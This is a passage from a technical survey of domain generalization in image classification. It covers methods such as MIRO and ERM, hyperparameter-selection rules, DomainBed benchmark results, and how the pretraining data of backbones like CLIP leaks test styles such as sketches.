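MIRO, from *Domain Generalization by Mutual-Information Regularization with Pre-trained Models* (2022), tries to keep what the backbone already knows. Its starting point is an imaginary "oracle model" whose features work in every domain. The pretrained network φ₀ stands in for this oracle, which gives an objective of the form:

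Σᵢ Rᵢ(w∘φ) − λ · I( φ(X) ; φ₀(X) )

I is mutual information, which measures how much information the new features contain about the old ones. It is hard to compute, so MIRO optimises a bound on it. The approach makes sense if pretraining has already produced good features for the target domain and training on a few source styles would damage them. Mixout is a cruder method with the same aim. It resets randomly chosen weights to their pretrained values during training.

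### Three rules for choosing the settings

Most of these methods have a strength λ or a similar setting, along with a learning rate and other hyperparameters (numbers that the developer fixes before training). Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz searched over values of λ for IRM between 0.1 and 100,000. At the low end, IRM is hardly different from ERM, and at the high end, the penalty can overwhelm the classification loss. The developer also has to choose a checkpoint, one of the versions of the network saved during training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for making these choices, and they distinguish three rules that earlier papers often left unstated.

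**Pooled source validation** uses the rule from the PACS procedure above to choose the settings as well as the checkpoint. This is sensible if the target resembles the sources.

**Leaving one source out** imitates the real problem by testing each network on a domain it was not trained on. If the target is sketches, the developer trains three networks for each choice of settings, leaving out photographs, paintings or cartoons in turn, and measures each network's accuracy on the omitted domain. The developer then picks the settings with the highest average accuracy and retrains on all three domains. This assumes that source and target domains are drawn from the same larger population, so accuracy on an omitted source predicts accuracy on the target.

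**The target-domain oracle** picks the settings with the highest accuracy on labelled target data. This leaks information about the target into the result, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider it a valid benchmarking method. They report it to show what the candidate settings could have achieved, and allow only 20 evaluations on the target per algorithm, always at the final checkpoint.

Papers don't always make the selection rule easy to identify. *DGSAM* (2025) describes its protocol as "leave-one-out cross-validation", by which it means holding out each target in turn, and it uses source validation data for selection. *PEER pressure* (2025), which trains on a single source domain, states that it tuned hyperparameters on the target test set, following earlier work. *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) uses one setting for all targets, but notes that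 standard practice selects hyperparameters separately for each. Under that standard practice, an average on PACS can combine four classifiers with four different settings.

No rule that chooses a checkpoint using only source data can be right for every target domain. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*. Their proof uses two checkpoints that disagree about a picture, one calling it a dog and the other a horse. One target domain consists only of that picture labelled "dog", and another consists only of the same picture labelled "horse". The source data are the same in both cases, so the rule makes the same choice, which is wrong for at least one of the targets. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the choice still isn't guaranteed to be right for both. The proof allows any target at all, but real targets are more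 orderly, so how well a rule works on them is an empirical question.

### The DomainBed comparison

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built the DomainBed software to compare methods under equal conditions. Its first version, from July 2020, covered nine algorithms: ERM, IRM, Group DRO, Mixup, CORAL, DANN, C-DANN, MMD (another feature-matching method) and MLDG, which simulates a change of domain during training. The seven datasets were PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita, DomainNet, Rotated MNIST and Colored MNIST.

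For each algorithm and target domain, they drew 20 random hyperparameter settings and applied all three selection rules to the resulting networks. They repeated this three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits, so their error bars include random variation from both the hyperparameter search and training. The study used 45,900 networks in total, of which only 16,740 are accounted for by the 31 possible targets in the seven datasets. Most of the rest were presumably trained for the selection rule that leaves one source domain out.

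On the five datasets of ordinary pictures, all nine algorithms started from the same ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and used the same augmentations (random crops, flips, colour changes and occasional conversion to greyscale).

| Algorithm | PACS, pooled source validation | All seven, pooled source validation | All seven, leaving one source out | All seven, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.7% | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
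| CORAL | 86.0% | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| MMD | 85.0% | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| MLDG | 84.8% | 66.8% | 64.2% | 69.1% |
| DANN | 84.6% | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
| IRM | 84.4% | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| Mixup | 84.3% | 67.1% | 63.6% | 69.0% |
| Group DRO | 84.1% | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |
| C-DANN | 82.8% | 66.1% | 61.1% | 68.7% |

No method beat ERM's overall average by more than a point under any of the three rules. On PACS, CORAL's lead of 0.3 points is smaller than ERM's standard error of 0.5. ERM also beat the best previously published averages on PACS (84.5%), VLCS, Office-Home and Rotated MNIST. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that this was due to the larger network, stronger augmentation and careful tuning, along with more training data for Rotated MNIST. They added that the result did not refute the earlier methods, which might improve with the same changes.

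Some differences on individual datasets were larger than those in the overall averages. Mixup beat ERM by 1.5 points on Office-Home, where both had small standard errors. Group DRO scored 33.7% on DomainNet, 7.5 points below ERM. DomainNet includes quick drawings that every method classifies badly, so Group DRO, which gives more weight to the worst domain, may have put too much weight on pictures it couldn't learn. Its settings may also have lowered its score. The paper's table lists a search range of 0.1 to 10 for Group DRO's η, while its example code has 0.001 to 0.1, and it is unclear which range the experiments used.

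The comparison is good evidence that these eight alternatives improved little on ERM for these datasets and this backbone, but it doesn't establish that ERM's results are close to the best possible. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz wondered whether we should expect a network trained only on photographs to classify cartoons.

### Selection on Colored MNIST

Colored MNIST shows most clearly how the selection rule can determine a method's score. Classifiers must sort coloured handwritten digits into two classes. A quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so a classifier that uses only the digit's shape can reach at most 75% accuracy. Colour agrees with the label in 90% of pictures in one domain, 80% in another and 10% in a third, where the relation is reversed.

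| Algorithm and rule | Target: colour agrees 90% | Target: colour agrees 80% | Target: colour agrees 10% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, pooled source validation | 72.7% | 73.2% | 10.0% | 52.0% |
| ERM, leaving one source out | 46.0% | 46.6% | 10.0% | 34.2% |
| ERM, oracle | 72.3% | 73.1% | 30.0% | 58.5% |
| IRM, pooled source validation | 72.0% | 73.2% | 10.1% | 51.8% |
| IRM, leaving one source out | 49.3% | 49.5% | 10.0% | 36.3% |
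| IRM, oracle | 72.7% | 72.8% | 65.2% | 70.2% |

When the reversed domain is the target, both source domains have reliable colours. A classifier that uses colour is right about 85% of the time on the pooled validation pictures, while one that uses shape can't exceed 75%. Pooled validation therefore selects networks that use colour, which fail on the target, and all nine algorithms scored between 10.0% and 10.5% there. The oracle found IRM networks that scored 65.2%, so IRM's search had produced networks that relied mostly on shape, but the source data could not be used to identify them. For the other two targets, the reversed domain is among the sources, so colour is almost useless in the pool and even ERM learns shape.

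Leaving one source out does worse still, for a different reason. There are only two source domains, so each trial network trains on one and is tested on the other. If the two have opposite colour patterns, a network that learns colour from one will get most of the other wrong and score below a network that learns nothing, which will get half right. The rule therefore probably favours settings under which the network barely learns, which would explain the many scores near 50%. Colored MNIST alone accounts for about 2.5 of the 3.2 points that ERM's overall average loses under this rule.

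In *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2022) reached 71.2% accuracy on average, and 69.7% on the reversed domain, without the oracle or any other target data. They first train an extractor whose output, combined with the class label, predicts which domain a picture came from. On Colored MNIST, this output should mostly encode colour. They then pair each validation picture with one that has nearly the same output but a different label, for example matching two red digits from opposite classes. Colour no longer predicts the label in the paired set, so accuracy on it measures the use of shape. They pair the training pictures in the same way. The method works here because the cue that distinguishes the domains is also the cue that the classifier should ignore. A developer would have to judge whether this is true for each new problem.

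The choice of rule matters less on PACS than on Colored MNIST, which is an extreme case, but its effect is still larger than most differences between algorithms. ERM scored 85.7% with pooled validation, 83.3% with one source left out and 87.1% with the oracle. Leaving one source out lowered accuracy most on sketches, from 79.1% to 73.5%.

### Attempts at a better source-only rule

In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, Zaveri (2026) used PACS to compare pooled validation with a rule that imitates the real problem by scoring each setting on left-out source domains, giving equal weight to its average and worst accuracy. The rule changed target accuracy by −0.12 points relative to pooled validation (95% interval −1.03 to +0.83) and needed three times as many trial networks.

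Zaveri then designed a second rule using the target results on VLCS and Office-Home. It shortlists the best 16 of 64 settings by pooled validation, then picks the one with the highest and steadiest accuracy on left-out sources. Zaveri fixed this rule before using two more datasets, Terra Incognita and SVIRO, which contains synthetic images of the interiors of ten car models. Across their 14 targets, the average gain over pooled validation was 0.10 points, with an interval from −0.69 to +0.96. The rule did worse than pooled validation on nine targets, even though its chosen settings scored better on left-out sources in all 14 cases.

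Several things could explain this. Each trial network trains on one domain fewer than the final network, so the best settings for one may not suit the other. Performance on the shift from photographs to cartoons may also be a poor predictor of performance on the shift to sketches. Noise could also play a part, since repeated training runs with the same settings on Terra Incognita typically varied by more than two points. Zaveri's experiments don't separate these explanations, and they used a ResNet-18 with short training runs. Still, they give no reason to train the extra networks, and pooled validation remains the sensible default.

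Pooled validation has trouble choosing between checkpoints because several often have almost the same accuracy. Liu and colleagues examined 540 training runs on PACS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita, with 51 checkpoints per run. Among the checkpoints within half a point of the best source accuracy, their rule picks the one that is best calibrated on source data, meaning that its confidence most closely matches its rate of correct answers. On the two datasets they had not used to design the rule, it slightly improved calibration on the target domain. Accuracy changed by +0.21 points, with an interval that includes zero. The rule could be useful if a detector will later rely on the classifier's probabilities, but the accuracy limit is essential. When Liu and colleagues selected by calibration alone, they picked the untrained network in about 95% of Office-Home runs. Its accuracy was around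 2%, and it was presumably well calibrated because it was hardly confident about anything.

### Methods that do beat ERM

Some later methods have beaten ERM under pooled source validation. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* uses this rule, and in its PACS results, given earlier, GMoE and SAGM averaged about three points more than ERM. EQRM also outperforms ERM on the DomainBed averages, although *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* warns that comparing methods by averages alone can mislead.

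Weight averaging has done well in several independent tests. Liu and colleagues tested an approximation of SWAD on Office-Home, across five training algorithms and 180 runs, and it scored 62.6%, compared with 61.0% for their own checkpoint rule. *High-Rate Mixout* (2025) reports that ensembles, which average the outputs of several networks, and DiWA, which averages the weights of separately trained networks, both outperform ERM. These methods need many training runs, and the tested versions each combined 18 networks, but a developer who has already run a hyperparameter search has those networks. DiWA produces a single network, so running it takes no more compute than running one trained with ERM, whereas an ensemble has to run all 18 networks on every picture.

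Other re-runs from 2026 are less encouraging. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* repeated ERM and CORAL on Terra Incognita with ResNet-50. CORAL scored 41.6% to ERM's 49.0%, whereas in the older published figures it led 47.6% to 46.1%. On Office-Home, CORAL's lead shrank from 2.2 points to 0.2. Together with the reversal on PACS described earlier, this suggests that much of the apparent advantage of feature matching depends on the details of a particular set of runs.

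*A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* (2026) is unusual in reporting a careful test of a new method that didn't work. The method learns a separate scaling factor for the features of each source domain. Over 384 runs in six conditions, it trailed ERM on all four datasets, by 1.0 points on PACS and by 3.0 on Terra Incognita. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.125, or 0.25 after correction for multiple tests), so the paper doesn't claim that ERM is better. But with only four datasets, a two-sided test of this kind can't produce a p-value below 0.125, so no difference could have been significant, however consistent it was.

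#### The effect of the backbone

Differences between backbones are far larger than any of these gains. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), ERM trained on a frozen ImageNet backbone averages 62.2% on PACS, with 93.2% on photographs and 37.6% on sketches. The paper's own method, which aims to learn causal features, adds about two points. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) trained linear classifiers on the features of newer backbones, also with pooled ERM. PACS accuracy ranged from 87.6% to 96.1% for three sizes of DINOv2, which was trained on unlabelled images, and from 95.0% to 98.6% for three versions of CLIP, which was trained to match web images with their captions. The paper's own method gives the classifier a short description of each domain, such as "a pencil sketch", and its advantage over ERM almost disappears with the largest backbones.

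CLIP can classify pictures without further training, by comparing a picture with phrases such as "a photo of a horse" and choosing the closest phrase. Fine-tuning on a few source styles can damage that ability, so a training method for CLIP also has to preserve it. *Generalizing Vision-Language Models with Dedicated Prompt Guidance* (Li, Min and colleagues, 2025) collects results for one mid-sized version of CLIP.

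| Method | PACS | VLCS | Terra Incognita |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with no further training | 96.2% | 81.8% | 33.8% |
| SWAD | 91.4% | 79.1% | 42.9% |
| MIRO | 95.6% | 82.2% | 54.3% |
| ERM, averaged with the original weights | 96.7% | 83.3% | 51.0% |
| The same, with GuiDG | 97.6% | 83.8% | 52.9% |
| CLIPood | 97.3% | 84.2% | 60.0% |

GuiDG, the paper's own method, learns a separate text prompt for each source domain and then a rule for weighting the prompts on each picture. CLIPood is an earlier fine-tuning method that also averages weights during training. SWAD and MIRO score lower on PACS than CLIP does without further training, although their results come from earlier publications and the settings may differ. SWAD averages only versions of the model from the fine-tuning run, so averaging doesn't protect against the whole run drifting away from useful pretrained features.

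PACS is nearly useless for comparing methods at this level, since the four best results are within 1.4 points of each other. Terra Incognita is much more informative. CLIP classifies a third of the benchmark's wildlife pictures correctly before further training, and accuracy after training differs by up to 17 points depending on the method.

Some gains over ERM on CLIP are larger than those on ResNet-50. *Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization* (2025) trains a model on each source domain, merges them, and reports an average of 79.0% on five datasets, compared with 74.3% for ERM and 70.3% for CLIP without fine-tuning. The size of the gain depends on the version of ERM used for comparison. Averaging the fine-tuned weights with CLIP's original weights takes almost no extra compute, and the tables for GuiDG imply a five-dataset average of 75.3% for ERM with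 this averaging and 78.3% for CLIPood.

For a new classifier, a developer should probably try a stronger backbone first and then weight averaging, choosing the settings on validation data pooled from the source domains. The pretraining data may already include the target style, which makes a high score harder to interpret but is no disadvantage in use. The more specialised objectives are worth trying when there is independent reason to believe their assumptions hold. For example, a hospital that knows its tissue slides differ from other hospitals' mainly in stain colour has good reason to train on slides with randomly altered stain colours.

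## Checking whether the target style leaked into training

Holding out the sketches in PACS keeps them out of the last stage of training, but information about sketches can still enter through the classifier's backbone, its settings or the design of the training method. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) compares the development of a classifier to a closed thermodynamic system. The developer works with the data, labels and expertise available before deployment, and any information about the target domain that enters from outside counts as leakage. After heavy leakage, a high score is weak evidence that the method will work on a truly new style.

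### How a target domain stops being unseen

Sketches, paintings and cartoons are common on the web, so a backbone pretrained on web images was almost certainly trained on some of them. OpenCLIP, the open-source version of CLIP, was trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) searched this collection for the nearest neighbours of benchmark pictures and found exact copies of some.

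A network pretrained on ImageNet has learned what photographs look like, as well as labels for a thousand categories, including dogs, elephants and guitars. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured how much this pretraining contributes to a ResNet-50's accuracy. They compared training only the last layer on the source domains, with the pretrained features fixed, against training the whole network. With PACS photographs as the target, the fixed features gave 97.7% and full training gave 97.4%, so the network gained nothing by adapting its features to paintings, cartoons and sketches. With sketches as the target, the fixed features gave 45.9% and full training gave 77.1%.

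On Office-Home, the fixed features averaged 67.9%, against 65.5% with full training. Full training did better when Yu and colleagues switched to MoCo-v2, a backbone pretrained on ImageNet pictures without their labels, which scored 57.3% with full training and 43.4% with fixed features. They take the advantage of fixed features in the first comparison as a sign of leakage through the labels. The evidence is indirect because, as they acknowledge, full training on a few styles can also damage good features.

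**Tuning on test accuracy.** Target labels can influence a classifier even if no target picture enters its training data, as happens when a developer uses the target-domain oracle to choose settings. Mucsányi and colleagues give the example of *Self-Challenging Improves Cross-Domain Generalization*. Its method, RSC, drops some of the network's features during training, and the paper compares several ways of choosing which ones. On the held-out domains of PACS, a ResNet-18 averaged 79.9% accuracy with no dropping, 81.1% with random dropping, 82.0% when the most active features were dropped and 82.9% when those with the largest gradients were dropped. RSC uses the best of these versions, so accuracy on the held-out domains influenced the method's design.

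In the DomainBed results that Yu and colleagues list for ResNet-50, RSC scores 85.2% on PACS and ERM scores 85.5%. The different backbone makes the comparison imperfect, but RSC would be expected to lose its advantage if some of the original gain came from tuning. Such leakage can be hard to spot. A developer might look at some target pictures before choosing settings, or limit the search to values that worked well on the target in earlier experiments.

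**Reuse of one test set.** Researchers have published scores on the same PACS images since 2017. They learn a little from each score about which ideas work on these four domains, and later researchers build on the ideas that scored well. Mucsányi and colleagues consider this much less severe than repeated tuning within one paper. They suggest using a test set about once per paper, publishing rankings instead of exact scores, adding random noise to reported accuracies and replacing benchmarks periodically. They also admit that the problem has no complete solution, because measuring generalisation to a domain requires using that domain. The size of the effect on PACS is hard to estimate without new images collected in the same way.

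### Duplicated pictures and shared style

If the pretraining data contains a copy of a test sketch of a horse, a model might recall the answer. Other sketches of horses can't provide the answer this way, but they teach the model what sketched horses look like. Both kinds of overlap undermine the claim that the target was unseen, but they have different remedies and seem to differ greatly in importance.

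Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, looked for duplicates and near neighbours of test pictures in training data. They used CLIP's image encoder to turn each picture into a list of numbers, and measured the similarity of two pictures by the cosine of the angle between their lists. They found that 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch had near duplicates in LAION-400M, while 0.04% had them in the ImageNet training set. CLIP correctly classified up to 69% of the duplicated sketches, but only 35% of the sketches with no close match.

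That difference overstates the effect of memory, since a sketch drawn in a common way is probably both easier to classify and more likely to have a close match. Duplicates could directly add at most 3.1 points to CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, even if CLIP got every duplicated sketch right only because it had seen a copy.

To test similar pictures as well as copies, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed every training picture x that was closer to some test picture t than anything in ImageNet was:

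remove x if s(t, x) > max over x′ in ImageNet of s(t, x′), for some t

They then retrained CLIP from scratch. Its accuracy on the corresponding benchmarks fell only slightly, so they concluded that close similarity to the test images could not explain most of CLIP's success.

However, their filter removed only close matches to test pictures, so it left most drawings in place. A sketch of a teapot stays in the training data if no test picture closely resembles it, and the model still learns about pencil lines from it. A later study with the same lead author applied a style classifier to one of the filtered training sets and found that at least 6.4% of it, or more than 11 million pictures, still consisted of drawings, paintings and similar images. By the same measure, the filter had removed only about a quarter of such pictures.

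### Training CLIP without drawings

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) removed the style itself in that later study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They divided pictures into natural images, which keep fine texture, and renditions (such as sketches, paintings and graphics), which have flat or simplified textures. A third category held ambiguous cases, such as a photograph of a tattooed arm.

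One of the researchers labelled 19,000 random pictures from LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M without near duplicates. The team trained style classifiers on 13,000 of these and kept the rest for validation and testing. Two other researchers relabelled the 3,000 test pictures, and the majority label matched the original on 93% of them. For each style, the team chose the classifier that found the most pictures of that style in the validation set while 98% of its selections were correct. This strict setting rejects a lot of usable data, because the classifier for natural images found only 41% of those in the validation set. The classifiers still produced two large collections, LAION-Natural with about 57 million pictures and LAION-Rendition with about 16 million.

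The test sets also contained images in the wrong style. In hand-labelled samples of 1,000 pictures, 101 of the DomainNet "paintings" and 49 of the ImageNet-Sketch "sketches" were natural images, and 111 of the DomainNet "photographs" were renditions. A model trained only on photographs could raise its score on a painting test by recognising the stray photographs, so the team used the style classifiers to remove them.

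They then trained a CLIP model from scratch on LAION-Natural and compared it with models trained on other datasets of the same size. All the models used ViT-B/32, one of the smaller CLIP architectures. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned tests, five with natural images and seven with renditions.

| Training set, 57 million pictures | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
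| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million pictures replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| LAION-Natural with 16 million pictures replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions was less than half that of the random sample, while accuracy on natural images was slightly higher. Putting renditions back was enough to restore the lost accuracy, as the third row shows. This helps to rule out the possibility that the loss came from the filter removing some other useful kind of picture along with the drawings. The LAION-Natural model scored 22.0% on the uncleaned rendition tests, so stray photographs had probably raised its score by about four points.

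In sketch recognition, "zero-shot" means that CLIP received no labelled examples for the task and worked from the class names alone. Its training data could still include sketches, and these results indicate that much of its accuracy on sketches depends on the drawings in that data. However, 17.8% is far above chance on tests with hundreds of classes, so the model learned something about drawings from photographs alone, though much less than CLIP's published scores suggest.

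The experiment leaves open whether a much larger model would do better with photographs alone. Mayilvahanan and colleagues repeated it with training sets of between 4 and 57 million pictures and calculated:

relative accuracy = accuracy after training on natural images / accuracy after training on an equal-sized random sample

The ratio stayed at around 0.4 for most rendition tests at every size. The researchers see no sign that it would change at larger scales, and they cite earlier work in which training data mattered much more than architecture. Their argument is reasonable, but it extrapolates from small models. Many web-trained backbones learn from hundreds of millions or billions of pictures, and a larger network might learn shape from photographs more thoroughly. A direct test would need a far larger collection of photographs with almost no drawings among them.

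#### Which exposure matters

In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) varied the training styles more finely. They started with captioned pictures, nearly all photographs, and added chosen styles and classes from DomainNet while keeping the total size comparable. They tested on several styles, but the table gives results only for sketches, all of the same set of classes.

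| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches of other DomainNet classes | 28.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 36.9% |
| Other styles, and sketches that include the tested classes | 44.3% |

Over 40% of the gain from the first row to the last came from training on other styles, without any sketches. This is genuine domain generalisation, and it supports the basic idea behind PACS that variety among the sources helps with a new style. However, accuracy on quick drawings remained poor no matter how varied the other styles were.

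In the third row, adding sketches to the training data surprisingly made accuracy on other sketches slightly worse. The classes in the added sketches were also possible answers in the test. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the model learned the shortcut that anything drawn as a sketch belongs to one of the classes it has seen sketched. Accuracy rose when they instead added sketches of classes that were not possible answers. A reader therefore can't tell how much sketches in the training data helped without knowing what they showed.

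### CLIP results on PACS

Teterwak and colleagues found that OpenCLIP scored 97.0% on PACS with no training on any of its domains. Fine-tuning the same model with ERM on three domains lowered its accuracy on the fourth to 85.2%. They also trained on 80% of the images from all four domains, including the target, and tested on the rest to get an upper bound of 97.2%. A method for CLIP can therefore gain about 12 points over ERM on PACS just by preserving the pretrained model's accuracy.

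A network without pretraining learns very little from the source domains. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch on PACS with weight averaging reached 36.3% accuracy, compared with about 14% for guessing. The same method reached 94.3% when it started from OpenCLIP.

Results by domain are less uniform for a smaller CLIP model. *CoDoL* compares a CLIP ResNet-50 that had no training on PACS with the DomainBed figures for ERM, which started from an ImageNet ResNet-50 and trained on three PACS domains. In *CoDoL* (2025), the results are:

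| Target domain | CLIP ResNet-50, no PACS training | ImageNet ResNet-50, ERM |
|---|---|---|
| Photo | 98.6% | 97.8% |
| Art painting | 89.4% | 88.1% |
| Cartoon | 93.6% | 77.9% |
| Sketch | 79.7% | 79.1% |

CLIP has a large advantage on cartoons, but on sketches it only matches an ImageNet backbone trained on the other three styles, even though the web contains many sketches. Training just a last layer on the source domains raised CLIP's sketch accuracy to 85.4%, so the source data can still improve accuracy when the backbone is weaker.

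#### Separating what the backbone had learned

Teterwak and colleagues wanted to know which target pictures fine-tuning methods get right. Similarity to the nearest pretraining picture turned out to be a weak guide. When they split PACS by this measure, accuracy was 97.2% on the more similar pictures and 95.6% on the others. They suspected that the presence of a similar picture mattered less than whether the model had learned to connect it with the right word, so they defined an alignment score:

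alignment(I, T) = f_I(I) · f_T(T) / ( ‖f_I(I)‖ ‖f_T(T)‖ )

Here f_I and f_T are CLIP's image and text encoders before fine-tuning, I is the image, and T is a phrase containing its correct label, such as "a photo of a horse". The score is high when the pretrained model already places the image close to its label.

The researchers used three score thresholds to sort the pictures in five DomainBed datasets. They discarded pictures scoring below 0.15, because many had wrong labels, and those above 0.40, because these often contained the label as written text. Of the remaining pictures, those above 0.21 went into DomainBed-IP ("in-pretraining") and those below it into DomainBed-OOP ("out-of-pretraining"). They chose 0.21 by eye, as the point where accuracy began to rise sharply. They split only the test pictures, and trained every method on the full source data.

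| Method | Well aligned, five datasets | Poorly aligned, five datasets | Well aligned, PACS | Poorly aligned, PACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, no source training | 79.0% | 48.1% | 98.5% | 81.4% |
| ERM | 71.1% | 47.0% | 87.1% | 76.9% |
| SWAD | 78.6% | 51.1% | 94.6% | 79.1% |
| MIRO | 81.7% | 52.4% | 97.6% | 84.7% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% | 97.7% | 87.2% |
| MIRO with weight averaging | 84.1% | 57.2% | 98.1% | 87.8% |
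| Training that includes the target | 91.0% | 75.8% | 97.8% | 92.9% |

All the methods did much worse on poorly aligned pictures. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly exploit pretrained features and learn few general features from the source data. The ERM row supports this, since ordinary fine-tuning left accuracy slightly below OpenCLIP's even on pictures the backbone had not learned well. On the poorly aligned pictures, however, CLIPood beat ERM by 10 points, and adding weight averaging alone to ERM gained 6.

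The counts for CLIPood on PACS show the same pattern. Among the 8,621 well-aligned pictures, it corrected 70 of OpenCLIP's mistakes and introduced 179 new ones. Among the 1,065 poorly aligned pictures, it corrected 62, introduced 15 and left 98 uncorrected. Overall, training on the source domains caused CLIPood to misclassify 62 more pictures than the original OpenCLIP backbone.

The names of the two groups imply more than the score can establish. A poorly aligned picture may well have been in the pretraining data, and the score can't show whether it was. CLIP also classifies pictures by the same kind of similarity, so a low score with the correct label partly reflects how hard the picture is for CLIP to classify. Some low-scoring pictures are hard for any model. Small objects tended to have lower scores, and even training on the target gave only 75.8% on the poorly aligned group.

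The gap between CLIPood and training on the target is a fairer measure of the problem. It grows from 6.3 points on well-aligned pictures to 18.7 on poorly aligned ones, but most of it comes from Terra Incognita, the wildlife dataset. Over the other four datasets, the gap averages 0.4 points on well-aligned pictures and 7.6 on poorly aligned ones. CLIPood therefore fails badly on the wildlife pictures, but on the other datasets it nearly matches training on the target where the backbone was already good and falls moderately short elsewhere.

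### Stricter protocols and harder tests

Yu and colleagues propose two changes to the DomainBed protocol. Researchers comparing methods should start from a backbone pretrained without labels, or from random weights if the dataset is large enough. They should also test each trained model on several target domains, because it is harder to tune the settings to suit several domains at once.

Yu and colleagues checked the second proposal by measuring how much accuracy rose when they chose settings with the oracle instead of source validation. On three domains of NICO++ (autumn, rock and dim light), the average gain was 0.49 points when they tuned for one target at a time and 0.10 when they tuned for all three together. On the quick drawings, photographs and sketches of DomainNet, the gain fell less, from 0.82 to 0.53. PACS has too few domains to tune for several targets together, so they still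 hold out one domain at a time on it.

They reran ten algorithms under the new rules. SWAD came first with the old ImageNet backbone and both new ones, beating ERM by an average of 2.0 to 3.3 points. RSC rose from seventh place to second, while Fishr, which seeks invariance across domains, fell from third to eighth with MoCo-v2 and to sixth with a vision transformer. RSC's rise suggests that its basic idea was sound, even though it had been tuned on the test domains.

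Some of the other changes in ranking mean little, because with the vision transformer the methods in second to sixth place were within 0.2 points of each other. Yu and colleagues also report that rankings from random weights correlate better with rankings from unlabelled pretraining (0.58 and 0.60) than with rankings from labelled pretraining (0.26), but ten algorithms are too few to estimate these correlations precisely. ImageNet contains many photographs, so a backbone pretrained on it without labels has still been trained on the style of PACS's photograph domain.

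Other researchers have kept web-trained backbones and looked for harder targets. Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other datasets, ranked by their distance from ImageNet. On the most distant datasets, every method that fine-tuned the whole model did worse than CLIP without fine-tuning. Their distance measure combines images and class names, and the image part alone hardly predicted the results (a correlation of −0.10, against −0.76 for the combination). The test therefore probably measures trouble with unfamiliar classes more than with unfamiliar styles.

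They also tried to remove DomainNet's styles from CLIP. They trained a small classifier to distinguish DomainNet pictures from random noise, and trained CLIP's image encoder so that the classifier couldn't tell them apart. Meanwhile, they continued ordinary training on 595,000 captioned pictures to preserve the rest of what CLIP had learned. Accuracy on DomainNet fell from 57.9% to 45.5% for sketches and from 12.1% to 0.3% for quick drawings. But accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch only fell from 32.3% to 30.7%, so the training had removed something about DomainNet but little of CLIP's general ability to recognise sketches.

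Son and colleagues' own method, CLIP-DCA, did best after this treatment, scoring 62.2% on ImageNet-R compared with 52.7% for the treated model before fine-tuning. It trains on 4,096 pictures in 512 styles, which they made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. The generator may have reintroduced some of the styles they had tried to remove.

*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by using six newly invented distortions that are unlikely to appear on the web. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures with matching colours, and another breaks it into bent vertical lines. Older tests with blur and noise no longer work for this purpose, because web collections contain many blurred and noisy pictures. By a standard measure of distance between image collections, LAION-C is about 70 from LAION, while the older benchmark ImageNet-C is about 40 from it.

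The best of the tested models matched or outperformed the best of 19 human observers, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds. This counts against the most pessimistic reading of the LAION-Natural experiment, because it shows that web-trained models can cope with some changes they have almost certainly never seen. However, a distorted photograph is a different challenge from a drawing.

### The user's view

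Someone who needs a program to recognise sketches has little reason to care whether it learned to do so in pretraining. Mucsányi and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system whose training data included everyone in the world. It would never have to generalise to a new face, and its users would be happy with it. Yu and colleagues agree that a developer who only wants high accuracy should use the strongest pretrained backbone available.

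This view is right for common styles. It also implies that if the target style is known in advance, collecting examples of it may help more than a better training method. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models trained on many photographs needed relatively few renditions to become good at renditions.

But the user still has to predict accuracy on new pictures, so it matters whether the model trained on copies of the test pictures or on other pictures in the same style. Learning from millions of other sketches will help with a new sketch, whereas memorising the test pictures won't. The user also needs the target to be well represented on the web. OpenCLIP scores 97.0% on PACS but 33.2% on Terra Incognita, where training on the target locations gives 92.4%. Photographs of wild animals are common online, but most don't look like night-time pictures from a fixed camera. A factory's inspection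 images or a hospital's scans may be rarer still, and for these the developer needs to know whether a method can generalise beyond its pretraining.

### Checklist for reading a reported score

1. Identify the backbone and its training data. If it learned from web pictures, assume that it has seen any common style.
2. Look for the accuracy of the same backbone without source training. If this is just as high, the new method has added nothing on that benchmark.
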